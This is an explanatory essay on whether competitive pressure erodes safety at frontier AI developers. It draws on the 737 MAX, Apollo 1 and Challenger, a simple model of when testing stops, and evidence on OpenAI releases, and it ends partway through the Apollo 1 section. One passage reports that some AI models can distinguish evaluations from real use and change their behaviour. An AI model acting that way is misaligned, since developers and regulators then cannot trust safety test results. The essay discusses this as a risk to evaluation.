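# Safety failures under competition in aviation, spaceflight and cars, and what they show about AI

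## The argument from past disasters to AI, and a way to test it

People in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI from causing serious harm, often compare AI companies with Boeing, Ford and NASA. Organisations with skilled staff and good reputations have built aircraft, spacecraft and cars that killed people, often under pressure from a rival or a deadline. The companies now building the most capable AI systems are also in a race, which, on this argument, makes them likely to fail in the same way. The usual examples are the Ford Pinto, a small 1970s car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind; the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people; Apollo 1, the American spacecraft in which three astronauts died in a launch-pad fire in 1967; and the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up shortly after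 launch in 1986, killing all seven people on board.

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Developers run evaluations before and after releasing a model, which are tests of what the model can do or tends to do, such as whether it could help someone break into a computer network or whether it deceives its users. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. A system card is a developer's report on one model's evaluations and safeguards.

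Developers began all of these practices voluntarily, and California now requires some of them by law. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), written by independent experts, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025 and found that the companies applied them unevenly. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), California's SB 53 requires certain developers to publish a framework, post a report before offering a new frontier model to others, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the date these duties took effect.

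### What the comparison claims

In the research agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) used the 737 MAX to argue that economic incentives and regulation alone would not lead competing developers to build safe models. They wrote that Boeing took shortcuts and pressured inspectors to keep pace with its competitors. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) widened the argument in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, discussing the Pinto and the 737 MAX alongside what they call the corporate AI race. They also cited the Bhopal gas leak of 1984, which killed thousands of people in India after the plant's owner had saved money on maintenance and training.

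Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside took their evidence that AI companies feel similar pressure from Microsoft. When the company launched an AI-powered search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today", and another executive, Sam Schillace, wrote internally that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry then about problems the company could fix later. They concluded from the disasters only that one can imagine similar pressures leading AI companies to release unsafe systems.

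The comparison has since spread into advocacy. Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) applied it to the executives of large AI companies, who, it added, have their personal legacies at stake as well as profit. Set out step by step, the argument runs:

1. Rivalry raises the cost of delay, meaning what an organisation loses for each week it postpones a release or launch.
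2. Organisations respond to a higher cost of delay by cutting safety work.
3. Frontier AI developers face the same kind of rivalry.
4. Frontier AI developers will therefore cut safety work too.

The historical argument rests mainly on the claim that organisations respond to the costs of delay by cutting safety. Authors choose their cases because a disaster happened, rather than at random from competitive industries. The cases can therefore show how pressure leads to harm, but not how often hurrying causes deaths, because they leave out firms that hurried without an accident and firms that answered a rival with a safer product. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own three cases, which are Challenger, the 737 MAX and the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island.

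Rivalry was also stronger in some of the disasters than in others. In a different chapter of their overview, Hendrycks and colleagues use Challenger to show that catastrophes happen even when competitive pressure is low, because the space race with the Soviet Union had largely died down by 1986. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), treats race dynamics, accidents and corporate indifference as different things that make AI risks worse, and puts Challenger under accidents and the Pinto under indifference.

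Competitive pressure is the loss an organisation expects if it is slower or more expensive than a rival company or state. Production pressure is pressure inside an organisation to meet its schedule, output targets and budget, whatever its outside source. NASA in 1986 had plenty of production pressure and, if Hendrycks and colleagues are right, little competitive pressure. A disaster under those conditions is still relevant to AI companies, which also have schedules and budgets, but it is weak evidence that competition is what makes them dangerous. It also suggests that ending the competition would not be enough to make them safe.

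The argument can also work without any company lowering its standards. Hendrycks and colleagues write that developers that follow rigorous procedures are slower and so risk losing out to less scrupulous ones, until the careless set the pace for everybody. This requires careless firms to do well. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on AI risk, argues that they often do. It points out that Boeing remained a giant of its industry after the 737 MAX, as Volkswagen did after cheating on emissions tests. These examples show that a large firm can survive being caught, but not whether either firm gained from cutting corners once settlements and lost sales are counted.

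### Why companies that prefer safety may still cut it

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, state the economics more carefully in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They describe a collective action problem, in which every party would be better off if all of them cooperated but each has reason not to. Suppose two companies are building similar systems, and both would rather see two well-tested systems on the market than two rushed ones. If only one tests thoroughly, the other gets ahead and takes the larger reward. Each company, even if it cares about safety, expects the other to rush and so rushes as well. They end up in about the same relative positions as if both had been careful, but with more dangerous products.

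Whether companies cooperate depends largely on what each expects of the other. Askell and colleagues find that cooperation becomes more likely when companies trust one another to reciprocate, when all gain a lot from joint caution, when a careful company loses little if its rival cheats, when the cheat gains little, and when all would be badly off if everyone cheated. Repeated dealings also help, since a company can respond to a rival's behaviour in the next round. OpenAI tried to influence such expectations by promising in its charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to artificial general intelligence first. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes the worry behind that promise, a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

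Drug companies do not fit a simple version of the argument, because they also gain from reaching the market early but do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and buyers make manufacturers bear more of the cost of a failure. They expect these forces to be weaker in AI. Buyers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and the developer may not know either. Much of the harm from a serious failure would fall on people who never bought the product. A company can pay damages only up to what it owns, so it has reason to give too little weight to the largest accidents.

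So competition harms safety when a company gains from moving fast and loses too little from failure, and both conditions are open to dispute in AI. On speed, Askell and colleagues acknowledge that firms that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that this advantage often outweighs the benefit of being first. They present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios.

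Some in the industry reject the argument about the cost of failure. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in September 2026 that market forces and competition will push companies to make their models safe, according to Fortune. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal and economic study of frontier AI, agrees for many kinds of accident, because customers notice when a product keeps failing and can switch to a rival's better one. It makes an exception for rare catastrophes, because a company gains no reliable advantage over competitors by working to prevent an event that may never happen and whose probability nobody can state with confidence. If that is right, a developer's good record on everyday faults reveals little about the risk of catastrophe, which worries people most.

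### A simple model of when testing stops

A small model shows where each of these considerations enters. It is an illustration only, and its numbers do not describe any real company. A firm has a product ready to test. Each week of testing costs it *c*, the cost of delay. Before testing, the product has a probability *h₀* of causing a serious accident, and testing divides that hazard by *e* (about 2.7) every *τ* weeks. If the accident happens, the firm itself loses *L*. The firm chooses the number of weeks, *t*, that minimises the sum of the two costs:

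*c·t + h₀·L·exp(−t/τ)*

The cost of waiting rises steadily with *t*, while the expected loss falls, fast at first and then slowly. The firm stops when one more week costs exactly as much as it saves, that is, when *c = (h₀·L/τ)·exp(−t/τ)*. Solving for *t* gives the best length of testing:

*t = τ·ln(h₀·L/(c·τ))*

At that point the residual hazard, the probability of a serious accident that remains when testing stops and people use the product, is *c·τ/L*.

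The last expression does not include the starting hazard. A firm with a more dangerous product tests for longer but stops at the same residual hazard, which depends only on the cost of delay, the speed of testing and the size of the firm's own loss. Doubling the cost of delay doubles the residual hazard. If *c·τ* exceeds *h₀·L*, the firm skips testing.

The following cases all have a true starting hazard of 10% and a *τ* of 8 weeks.

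| Cost of delay per week | Loss the firm would bear | Starting hazard the firm believes in | Weeks of testing | True residual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 billion | 10% | 20.2 | 0.8% |
| $50 million | $10 billion | 10% | 7.3 | 4% |
| $50 million | $100 billion | 10% | 25.8 | 0.4% |
| $10 million | $10 billion | 1% | 1.8 | 8% |

If a rival's arrival raises the cost of a week's delay from $10 million to $50 million, the company cuts testing by almost two thirds and an accident becomes five times as likely. The 737 MAX comparison relies on this effect, and a fixed launch date works in much the same way.

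Raising the loss to $100 billion more than reverses this effect. The firm now tests for longer than the unhurried firm in the first row, even though each week costs it five times as much. This is the drug-company explanation in numbers. One can also read the two $50 million rows as a single accident that does $100 billion of damage, of which the firm would pay $10 billion. The other $90 billion is an external cost, the part of a loss that falls on people other than the organisation that took the risk. The firm stops testing at 4%, whereas a firm liable for the full amount would continue to 0.4%. This category includes cars that buyers would not pay extra to make safer, and a manufacturer that puts a low price on the deaths it expects, as Ford's critics say it did with the Pinto.

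An outside check, by contrast, takes the decision to stop testing away from the firm. Suppose a regulator allows no release until the residual hazard is below 1%. That takes 18.4 weeks of testing, whatever the cost of delay. The firm that would have stopped after 7.3 weeks has to continue, while the unhurried firm, which tests for 20.2 weeks anyway, is unaffected. If the rule also binds the firm's rivals, the firm loses less by waiting, because they aren't taking its customers in the meantime. The rule depends on an inspector who can measure the hazard independently. Under delegated certification, a regulator lets a manufacturer's own employees check compliance on the regulator's behalf, so the firm again does part of the measuring itself.

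In the United States, government safety checks on frontier AI before release have so far been largely voluntary. An August meeting at the White House led to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). On 29 September, six companies signed a further set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

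The testing model treats a firm's loss from delay as fixed, though in a race it depends on what the other firms do. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this dependence. Three AI labs each decide how much of their computing power to use for making models more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three, but each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. A lab that arrives earlier also has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan calculates how much a further month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard to be worth accepting. The threshold is 0.25 percentage points for the three labs acting together and about 8.3 for a lab in the race. Ignoring the danger to the others accounts for only 0.5 points of the difference, and the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5. The industry as a whole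 gains nothing from that contest, because one of the three labs wins the prize however fast they go.

In this calculation, the racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months. These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months, and a 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed, from a published scenario, then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at that pace. The model therefore cannot show that real companies are racing for the prize. On these assumptions, though, ignoring harm to others is too weak a motive to explain such a fast race.

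Gan's model also gives a reason for caution about relying on audits. When every lab in the model must raise safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing, the labs also speed up their capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 54%. The White House accord provides for audits but sets no limit on speed.

The testing model's largest weakness is that it assumes the firm knows the hazard. The last row of the table shows what happens when the firm underestimates it. A firm that puts a 10% hazard at 1% stops testing after less than two weeks, believing it has reached 0.8%, and releases a product with an 8% chance of a serious accident. It has the lowest cost of delay in the table and the most dangerous product. Several of the historical disasters look more like this than like a deliberate trade-off. Before Challenger, for example, a run of safe flights had made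 a known fault seem acceptable, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. She contrasted this with the view of the firm as an amoral calculator, which knowingly breaks a safety norm because the gain exceeds the expected penalty. Making a firm that underestimates the hazard pay more for accidents corrects only part of the problem, because the firm still multiplies the larger loss by too small a probability.

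Tests can introduce the same error. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release on an expert review, reports that some AI models can now distinguish evaluations from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. In the hazard model, this means that such tests remove less hazard per week than the developer thinks. If the true *τ* is 16 weeks but the firm in the first row believes it is 8, the firm still stops after 20.2 weeks, leaving a residual hazard of 2.8% instead of 0.8%.

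People under pressure may not weigh the hazard at all. In the laboratory race described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' unsafe choices varied with the state of the competition but not with the level of risk.

### When a mechanism transfers to AI

Pressure can lead to harm in many ways, so the comparison between AI companies and past cases is easier to test one mechanism at a time. A single verdict on whether AI companies are "like Boeing" would settle little. A mechanism transfers to AI if its conditions are present there and evidence shows it at work. Both are necessary. For example, if an AI company has a lot to lose from delay, shortened testing is likely enough to look for, but that doesn't show the company shortened any tests.

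Much of the existing literature identifies the conditions for disaster and goes no further. Barkett and colleagues find four mechanisms in the disasters they study: production pressure, false assurance from past success, an organisational structure that keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, and the erosion of independent oversight. They argue that all four are observable in AI development. Their evidence includes the safety researchers who have left frontier developers in public protest and the way developers have rewritten their frameworks. But they grant that "consistency is not proof". A company might rewrite its framework because its standards are slipping or because it is learning. Barkett and colleagues add that people in AI are far more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, though they doubt that awareness protects an organisation whose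 structure has not changed.

They propose using timing and direction to distinguish learning from drift under pressure. If a developer is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information, and its thresholds should become better defined or stricter. If its standards are drifting, revisions should follow competitive events such as a rival's release, and the wording should grow more permissive. The same reasoning applies to the length of evaluations before and after a competitor's launch, and to releases that go ahead over the written objections of the developer's own staff. A developer that is learning may still relax a threshold because a better experiment has shown the danger to be smaller, but relaxing it the week after a rival's launch, with no new finding, would be evidence for the comparison with Boeing.

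## Answering a rival's launch with a modified product: the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX in response to the A320neo, which Airbus, its main competitor in airliners, launched in December 2010. The A320neo was a version of an existing short-haul jet with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency, and Boeing sold the 737 to the same kind of customer. Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reconstructed what Boeing did next in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), using an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews.

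At first Boeing's managers played down the threat. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran the airliner division, told employees that he didn't expect Boeing to put new engines on the 737, because the business case was hard to make. He thought the right answer was probably a new small aircraft towards the end of the decade. Boeing had been considering one since 2005.

That spring the head of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, phoned Boeing's chief executive to warn him that American was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. The committee's source for the call is the New York Times, not Boeing's records. On 20 July American ordered 260 Airbus aircraft, half of them A320neos. It also promised to buy 100 existing 737s and 100 re-engined ones, although Boeing had not yet formally launched a re-engined 737. Boeing launched it on 30 August, with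 commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft.

Richard Aboulafia, an aviation analyst, estimated that re-engining the 737 would cost about $3 billion and a new aircraft about $10 billion. Modifying the 737 was also quicker, and it let Boeing apply to amend the certificate that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had first issued for the 737 in 1967. The MAX could therefore keep some old features. Most airliners certified since 1982 have a display that lists faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The FAA let Boeing leave this display out of the MAX after Boeing argued that installing it would be impractical and expensive.

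### The aim of avoiding simulator training

Airlines wanted pilots of the previous 737, the 737 NG, to move to the MAX with little retraining. The FAA sorts such training into five levels, A to E. Level A may require only reading a bulletin. Level B permits lectures or computer lessons, followed by a test. Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing aimed to keep the training for the MAX at Level B or below.

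Boeing had a contractual reason to meet that target. In December 2011 it agreed to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on another 191, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In 2015 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 also warned that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some airlines, because there weren't enough simulators.

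The training target affected engineering decisions. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee that Level B was a "design objective". In 2013 an engineer proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator, which calculates the aircraft's speed so that pilots can check the measured speed against it. Boeing's newer 787 already had one. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. In July 2014 Boeing announced that 737 NG pilots would not need a simulator course. The FAA did not provisionally approve Level B until August 2016, and the training it approved took about two hours on a computer.

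Boeing had therefore promised its customers something that only the regulator could grant. From then on, any new feature that pilots might need to practise could cost Boeing money, regardless of its effect on safety.

### How MCAS worked

One such feature was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that Boeing needed because of the new engines. The 737 sits low because it was designed when passengers usually boarded by stairs and ground crews loaded luggage by hand. The NG's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, compared with 29 inches on Boeing's 757. To fit the MAX's larger engines, Boeing mounted them higher and further forward and lengthened the nose gear by about eight inches.

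The new position changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. On the MAX, engine thrust at a high angle tended to push the nose up further. Also, in a tight, high-speed turn that manufacturers must perform for certification, the control column's resistance slackened as test pilots pulled back on it, whereas FAA rules call for a smooth response. Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, which didn't solve the problem, and then turned to the MCAS software. When MCAS detected a high angle of attack, it pushed the nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

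The first version worked only at higher speeds, when both the angle of attack and the force of the turn were unusually high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016 test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly when it approached a stall at low speed. On 30 March Boeing's managers approved a version that could act at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. Boeing did not then repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

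Later that morning, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot did. Boeing says it told the FAA about the wider operating range many times and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. But a review by aviation authorities from several countries found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans to describe the change.

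#### One sensor

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. With no backup, that sensor was a single point of failure, a part whose fault alone can cause an accident. If it wrongly indicated a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down, pause, and push again for as long as the false reading lasted. These sensors are exposed to birds and ground equipment. CNN found at least 216 reports to the FAA since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment.

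Boeing had already built a more forgiving version of MCAS for a military refuelling aircraft, the KC-46. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and had less power. The pilot could stop it by pulling back on the control column.

Boeing's engineers raised the danger. In December 2015 one asked, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" (AOA is angle of attack). After a test flight in June 2016, another asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. A third engineer, asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, thought it wasn't, but added that a pilot might "fight the MCAS input" and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. Participants in a meeting that month concluded that other systems would respond to a faulty reading and that MCAS needed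 no redesign.

The aircraft was also supposed to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed. A software error disabled this alert on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered the problem in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020.

#### The pilot as the backup

Boeing accepted a single sensor for MCAS because it did not rate a false activation as dangerous enough to require a second. It expected pilots to mistake a false activation for a runaway stabiliser and follow the existing procedure of switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. Boeing relied on FAA guidance, which assumed that pilots would recognise and counter such a fault within four seconds.

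Boeing's own tests gave it reason to doubt that pilots would respond quickly enough to an unwanted MCAS activation. In November 2012, two of its test pilots faced this situation in a simulator. One, working closely with a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", which in FAA usage means multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft. The engineer who reported the results asked whether pilots with "training/knowledge" of MCAS would respond quickly enough, or whether Boeing should assume that some would not. Boeing kept the more optimistic assumption and later took MCAS out of the manual, so pilots would not learn about it there.

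Boeing recorded the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no sign that the company had shared the result with the FAA, airlines or pilots. Boeing replied that it had no duty to do so.

The simulator test was also easier than a real failure. A false sensor reading would set off several other warnings at once, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to them all together. The international review found no studies to support the FAA's assumption about reaction times.

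#### A new function under an old name

In the spring of 2013 Boeing employees discussed what to call MCAS. According to a company database, they were concerned that every new term meant changing manuals and training, which cost Boeing and its customers money. They noted in the minutes of their meeting that stressing the novelty of MCAS might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name internally but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, a system 737s already had. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed.

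The description was technically correct, since MCAS was part of the speed trim system. Boeing also did not hide MCAS from the regulator, and told the committee in 2020 that its staff had repeatedly named it to the FAA and called it new. But the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA gave MCAS no special attention because Boeing presented it as a modification that would rarely activate. FAA staff wrote 88 "issue papers" on features of the MAX that needed a closer look, and none dealt specifically with MCAS. The international review concluded that FAA specialists would probably have required an issue paper on MCAS if they had fully understood it.

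After the first crash, the FAA drafted a review of its own work on MCAS and found no breach of its regulations. So, at least as the FAA read the rules, no one had to break them for the faulty system to be certified.

### The two flights

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. On the next flight the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, recognised the problem and told the crew to use the two switches that cut power to the stabiliser motor. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser or the switches.

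The aircraft took off again the next morning as Lion Air flight 610, with a different crew and the sensor still giving false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots, who did not know the system existed, struggled to hold it up amid confusing alarms. Thirteen minutes after take-off the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi. The aircraft had no known technical faults. Soon after take-off its left sensor began to give false readings, and MCAS activated four times during the six-minute flight. All 157 people on board died. Pilots could already have learned about MCAS from messages Boeing sent to airlines after the first crash.

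### Did competition cause the crashes?

The evidence for some of the steps leading from Airbus's launch to these deaths is better than for others. Republicans on the House committee called the main source, the committee staff's report, "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. This is a reason to be cautious about the staff's broader judgements, such as their charge of a "culture of concealment", but it matters less for the contracts, emails and test results they quote. The NTSB, the inspector general and the international review separately reached several of the same technical conclusions.

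Other accounts emphasize the airlines' role. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the European Union banned it from 2007 to 2016. A Lion Air mechanic offered photographs as proof that he had repaired the sensor properly, but investigators found that the photographs showed a different aircraft. The FAA later closed the American company that had rebuilt the sensor. At Ethiopian Airlines, the captain had reportedly not trained on the company's MAX simulator, and the first officer had only 207 hours on the 737. The Lion Air flight of 28 October shows that a crew could survive the failure.

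But the crew that landed safely had a third pilot to help. Both captains who died had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, so they were not novices. The NTSB compared the two fatal flights with the one that landed and found that the pilots responded differently on each, and never as Boeing had assumed. Poor maintenance can explain why Lion Air's sensor was wrong, but not why a single wrong reading was enough to put the aircraft into a dive. Better maintenance or a quicker crew might have prevented either crash, but other airlines would still have been exposed to the same fault.

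A different objection accepts that Boeing was at fault but gives Airbus a smaller role. On this view, the trouble began in 1997, when Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas, a rival manufacturer, and put profit ahead of engineering. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and became Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing was "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". Current and former employees described much the same change to the committee with regret, but they had chosen to come forward, so their views may not be typical. The economist William Lazonick calculated that Boeing spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends between 2013 and 2019, and argued that this may have left too little for testing and safety analysis.

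The dates help to separate these explanations. The share buybacks that Lazonick counted began after 2011, so they cannot have caused the decision to re-engine the 737, though they suggest that Boeing could later have afforded more safety work. The merged company's culture had not already settled the matter either, since Albaugh still preferred a new aircraft in January 2011, 14 years after the merger. He changed course after American turned to Airbus. Boeing's finances probably did make the cheaper option more attractive, as it was losing tens of millions of dollars on each 787. But the reversal within eight months is good evidence that a rival determined what Boeing built and when.

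The link from rivalry to the training target is also well supported. Boeing was competing for airlines that wanted their pilots to move to the new plane easily, and its contract with Southwest set a financial penalty for missing the target. Internal documents connect the target to the rejected airspeed indicator and to the way Boeing described MCAS.

The choice of a single sensor is harder to blame on competition. The aircraft already carried a second sensor, so using only one didn't save Boeing the price of a part. In the emails about faulty readings, engineers discussed how pilots and other systems would react, and did not mention Airbus or cost. Production pressure may have discouraged them from looking further. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and in 2012, to save money, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from retesting the aircraft's electronics. It is unknown whether those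 hours would have exposed the fault.

Airbus faced the same rivalry and also put new engines on an old design, but the resulting A320neo has had no similar pair of crashes. Competition and modification were therefore not enough to cause the 737 MAX disaster. It also required an airframe that sat too low for its new engines, software that relied on one sensor, and a promise to customers that discouraged Boeing from telling pilots about the software.

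The costs also suggest that Boeing underestimated the hazard rather than knowingly accepting it to save money. By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion, almost 50 times the largest rebate it could have owed Southwest. Even a company that cared only about its own losses should have paid that rebate to avoid a 2% chance of such a bill. The comparison leaves out other sales that Boeing might have lost, but the gap is wide. The engineers' emails likewise suggest that people at Boeing thought the hazard was much smaller than it was. Their error matches the case in the earlier testing model where a firm believes a 10% hazard is 1%. Competition made the error more likely because it gave Boeing a reason to prefer the reassuring answer about its pilots.

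### Release timing and model variants in AI

Observers can check whether AI developers, like Boeing, time products to a rival's launch or present new products as variants that need less scrutiny.

There is some evidence of the first. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. In early December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly declared a "code red", telling staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. This looks like Boeing's response to its rival in 2011, and like Microsoft's talk of a race in 2023. But OpenAI told reporters that the extra resources, though helpful, were not the reason it released the model that week. It published safety results alongside the model, and the projects it reportedly postponed were commercial ones. The episode shows that a developer rearranged its work in response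 to a rival, but not that it did less to make the model safe.

The difference in speed also makes this kind of rivalry in AI more likely to shorten testing than to compromise a model's design. Boeing took five and a half years to get the MAX from launch to certification, so Airbus's move could influence the whole design. A developer that answers a rival within weeks must already have built most of its model, but it can still decide how long to test the model and when to release it.

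The clearest example of a model released with less documentation is GPT-4.1. OpenAI launched it in April 2025 without a separate system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. This argument is reasonable for new dangerous abilities, since a model that can do no more than its predecessors is unlikely to add many. It is less convincing for other risks, because a model can be no more capable than an earlier one and still behave worse, for example by refusing fewer harmful requests. Boeing's label for MCAS was also accurate, but it drew attention away from what had changed.

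Such labels now have legal consequences for AI developers, because the reporting duty in California's SB 53 also covers a "substantially modified" version of an existing frontier model. A developer in a hurry has a reason to decide that its changes are not substantial, much as Boeing had a reason to want Level B pilot training.

No serious accident is publicly known to have resulted from the release of GPT-5.2 or GPT-4.1. The evidence about motive is also weaker than in the Boeing case. The 2013 minutes show Boeing employees choosing a description to avoid scrutiny, whereas the only evidence for GPT-4.1 is OpenAI's public explanation, which is consistent with an honest judgement that the model posed little new risk.

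## Testing against a fixed date: Apollo 1

On 27 January 1967, the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died in a fire inside their spacecraft while rehearsing its countdown on a launch pad in Florida. They were due to take off on 21 February as the first crew of Apollo, NASA's programme to land people on the Moon. NASA was racing to meet a national deadline for the landing.

The deadline came from rivalry with the Soviet Union, which put the first man in orbit in April 1961. President Kennedy ordered a review of how the United States could respond. In his report to Kennedy, reprinted in *Exploring the Unknown*, Vice President Johnson identified a Moon landing by 1966 or 1967 as the first dramatic project in which America could win. In May, Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to a landing before the end of the decade. By January 1967, NASA had less than three years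 left and had not yet flown a crew in an Apollo spacecraft.

### From the deadline to the launch pad

In 1965 Samuel Phillips, the general who directed Apollo, reviewed the work of North American Aviation, which was building the spacecraft. According to NASA's introduction to his papers, he wanted to know why the spacecraft and one stage of the Moon rocket were behind schedule and over budget. The review team said it conducted the review because of the company's "continual failure" to make the progress that Apollo required. It also criticised the quality of the company's work. After the fire, investigators discovered that NASA's head, James Webb, had apparently never heard of the review.

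The Phillips review dealt with management, cost and delay, though writers often treat it as an ignored warning of the fire. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, which displays a Senate memo about the review, says the review had little direct bearing on the disaster. The review is better evidence of the pressure on the contractor, which NASA was pushing to work both faster and more carefully.

Others did warn about fire. In September 1966 Hilliard Paige, an executive at General Electric, wrote to Joseph Shea, who managed the spacecraft for NASA, about the danger of fire in pure oxygen. Shea replied in December that his team thought they had enough margin to keep a fire from starting, but that they would have problems if one did. The crew had also complained about the amount of flammable material in the cabin, and Shea had told his staff to deal with it.

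North American had delivered the spacecraft to Florida in August 1966 with 113 significant engineering changes still to make, and engineers ordered 623 more after it arrived. At 5.30 p.m. on the day before the rehearsal, the test team received 209 pages of revisions to the procedure.

### How the fire killed the crew

Technicians sealed the three men in and filled the cabin with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, about two pounds above the pressure of the air outside. In orbit the cabin would have held oxygen at only about five pounds, but on the ground NASA kept the pressure inside higher than outside, as it would for a launch. Air is about a fifth oxygen, so the cabin contained more than five times as much oxygen as the same volume of air, and materials that barely burn in air burn fiercely in those conditions.

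The cabin held a lot of flammable material, including nylon netting, foam and Velcro. It also had vulnerable wiring, and its pipes often leaked flammable coolant. According to *Moonport*, a NASA history of the launch site, investigators checked every wire but could conclude only that a minor malfunction or failure had most probably started the fire. They thought the most likely source was an electrical arc near the floor.

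An astronaut reported the fire at 6.31 p.m. The inner hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut. Even in good conditions the crew would have needed at least 90 seconds to get out. The cabin burst about 15 seconds after the first report, and the men soon lost consciousness from the toxic gases. Workers on the pad, struggling with smoke and heat, took about five minutes to open the hatches.

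NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket contained no fuel. No fire or medical team was standing by, and nobody had written a procedure for a fire inside the spacecraft.

NASA made some of these choices for reasons other than saving time. North American had suggested a hatch that opened outwards with explosive bolts, but NASA feared it might open by accident, as Grissom's hatch appeared to have done after he landed in the sea in 1961. Mixing nitrogen into the oxygen would have made the spacecraft heavier and more complicated, and a fault in the mixture could have suffocated the crew.

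### What the investigators blamed

NASA appointed the Apollo 204 Review Board, named after the mission's official number, to investigate. The Board found the test conditions "extremely hazardous", though neither NASA nor the contractor had recognised this beforehand, according to NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968), an extract from a Senate report.

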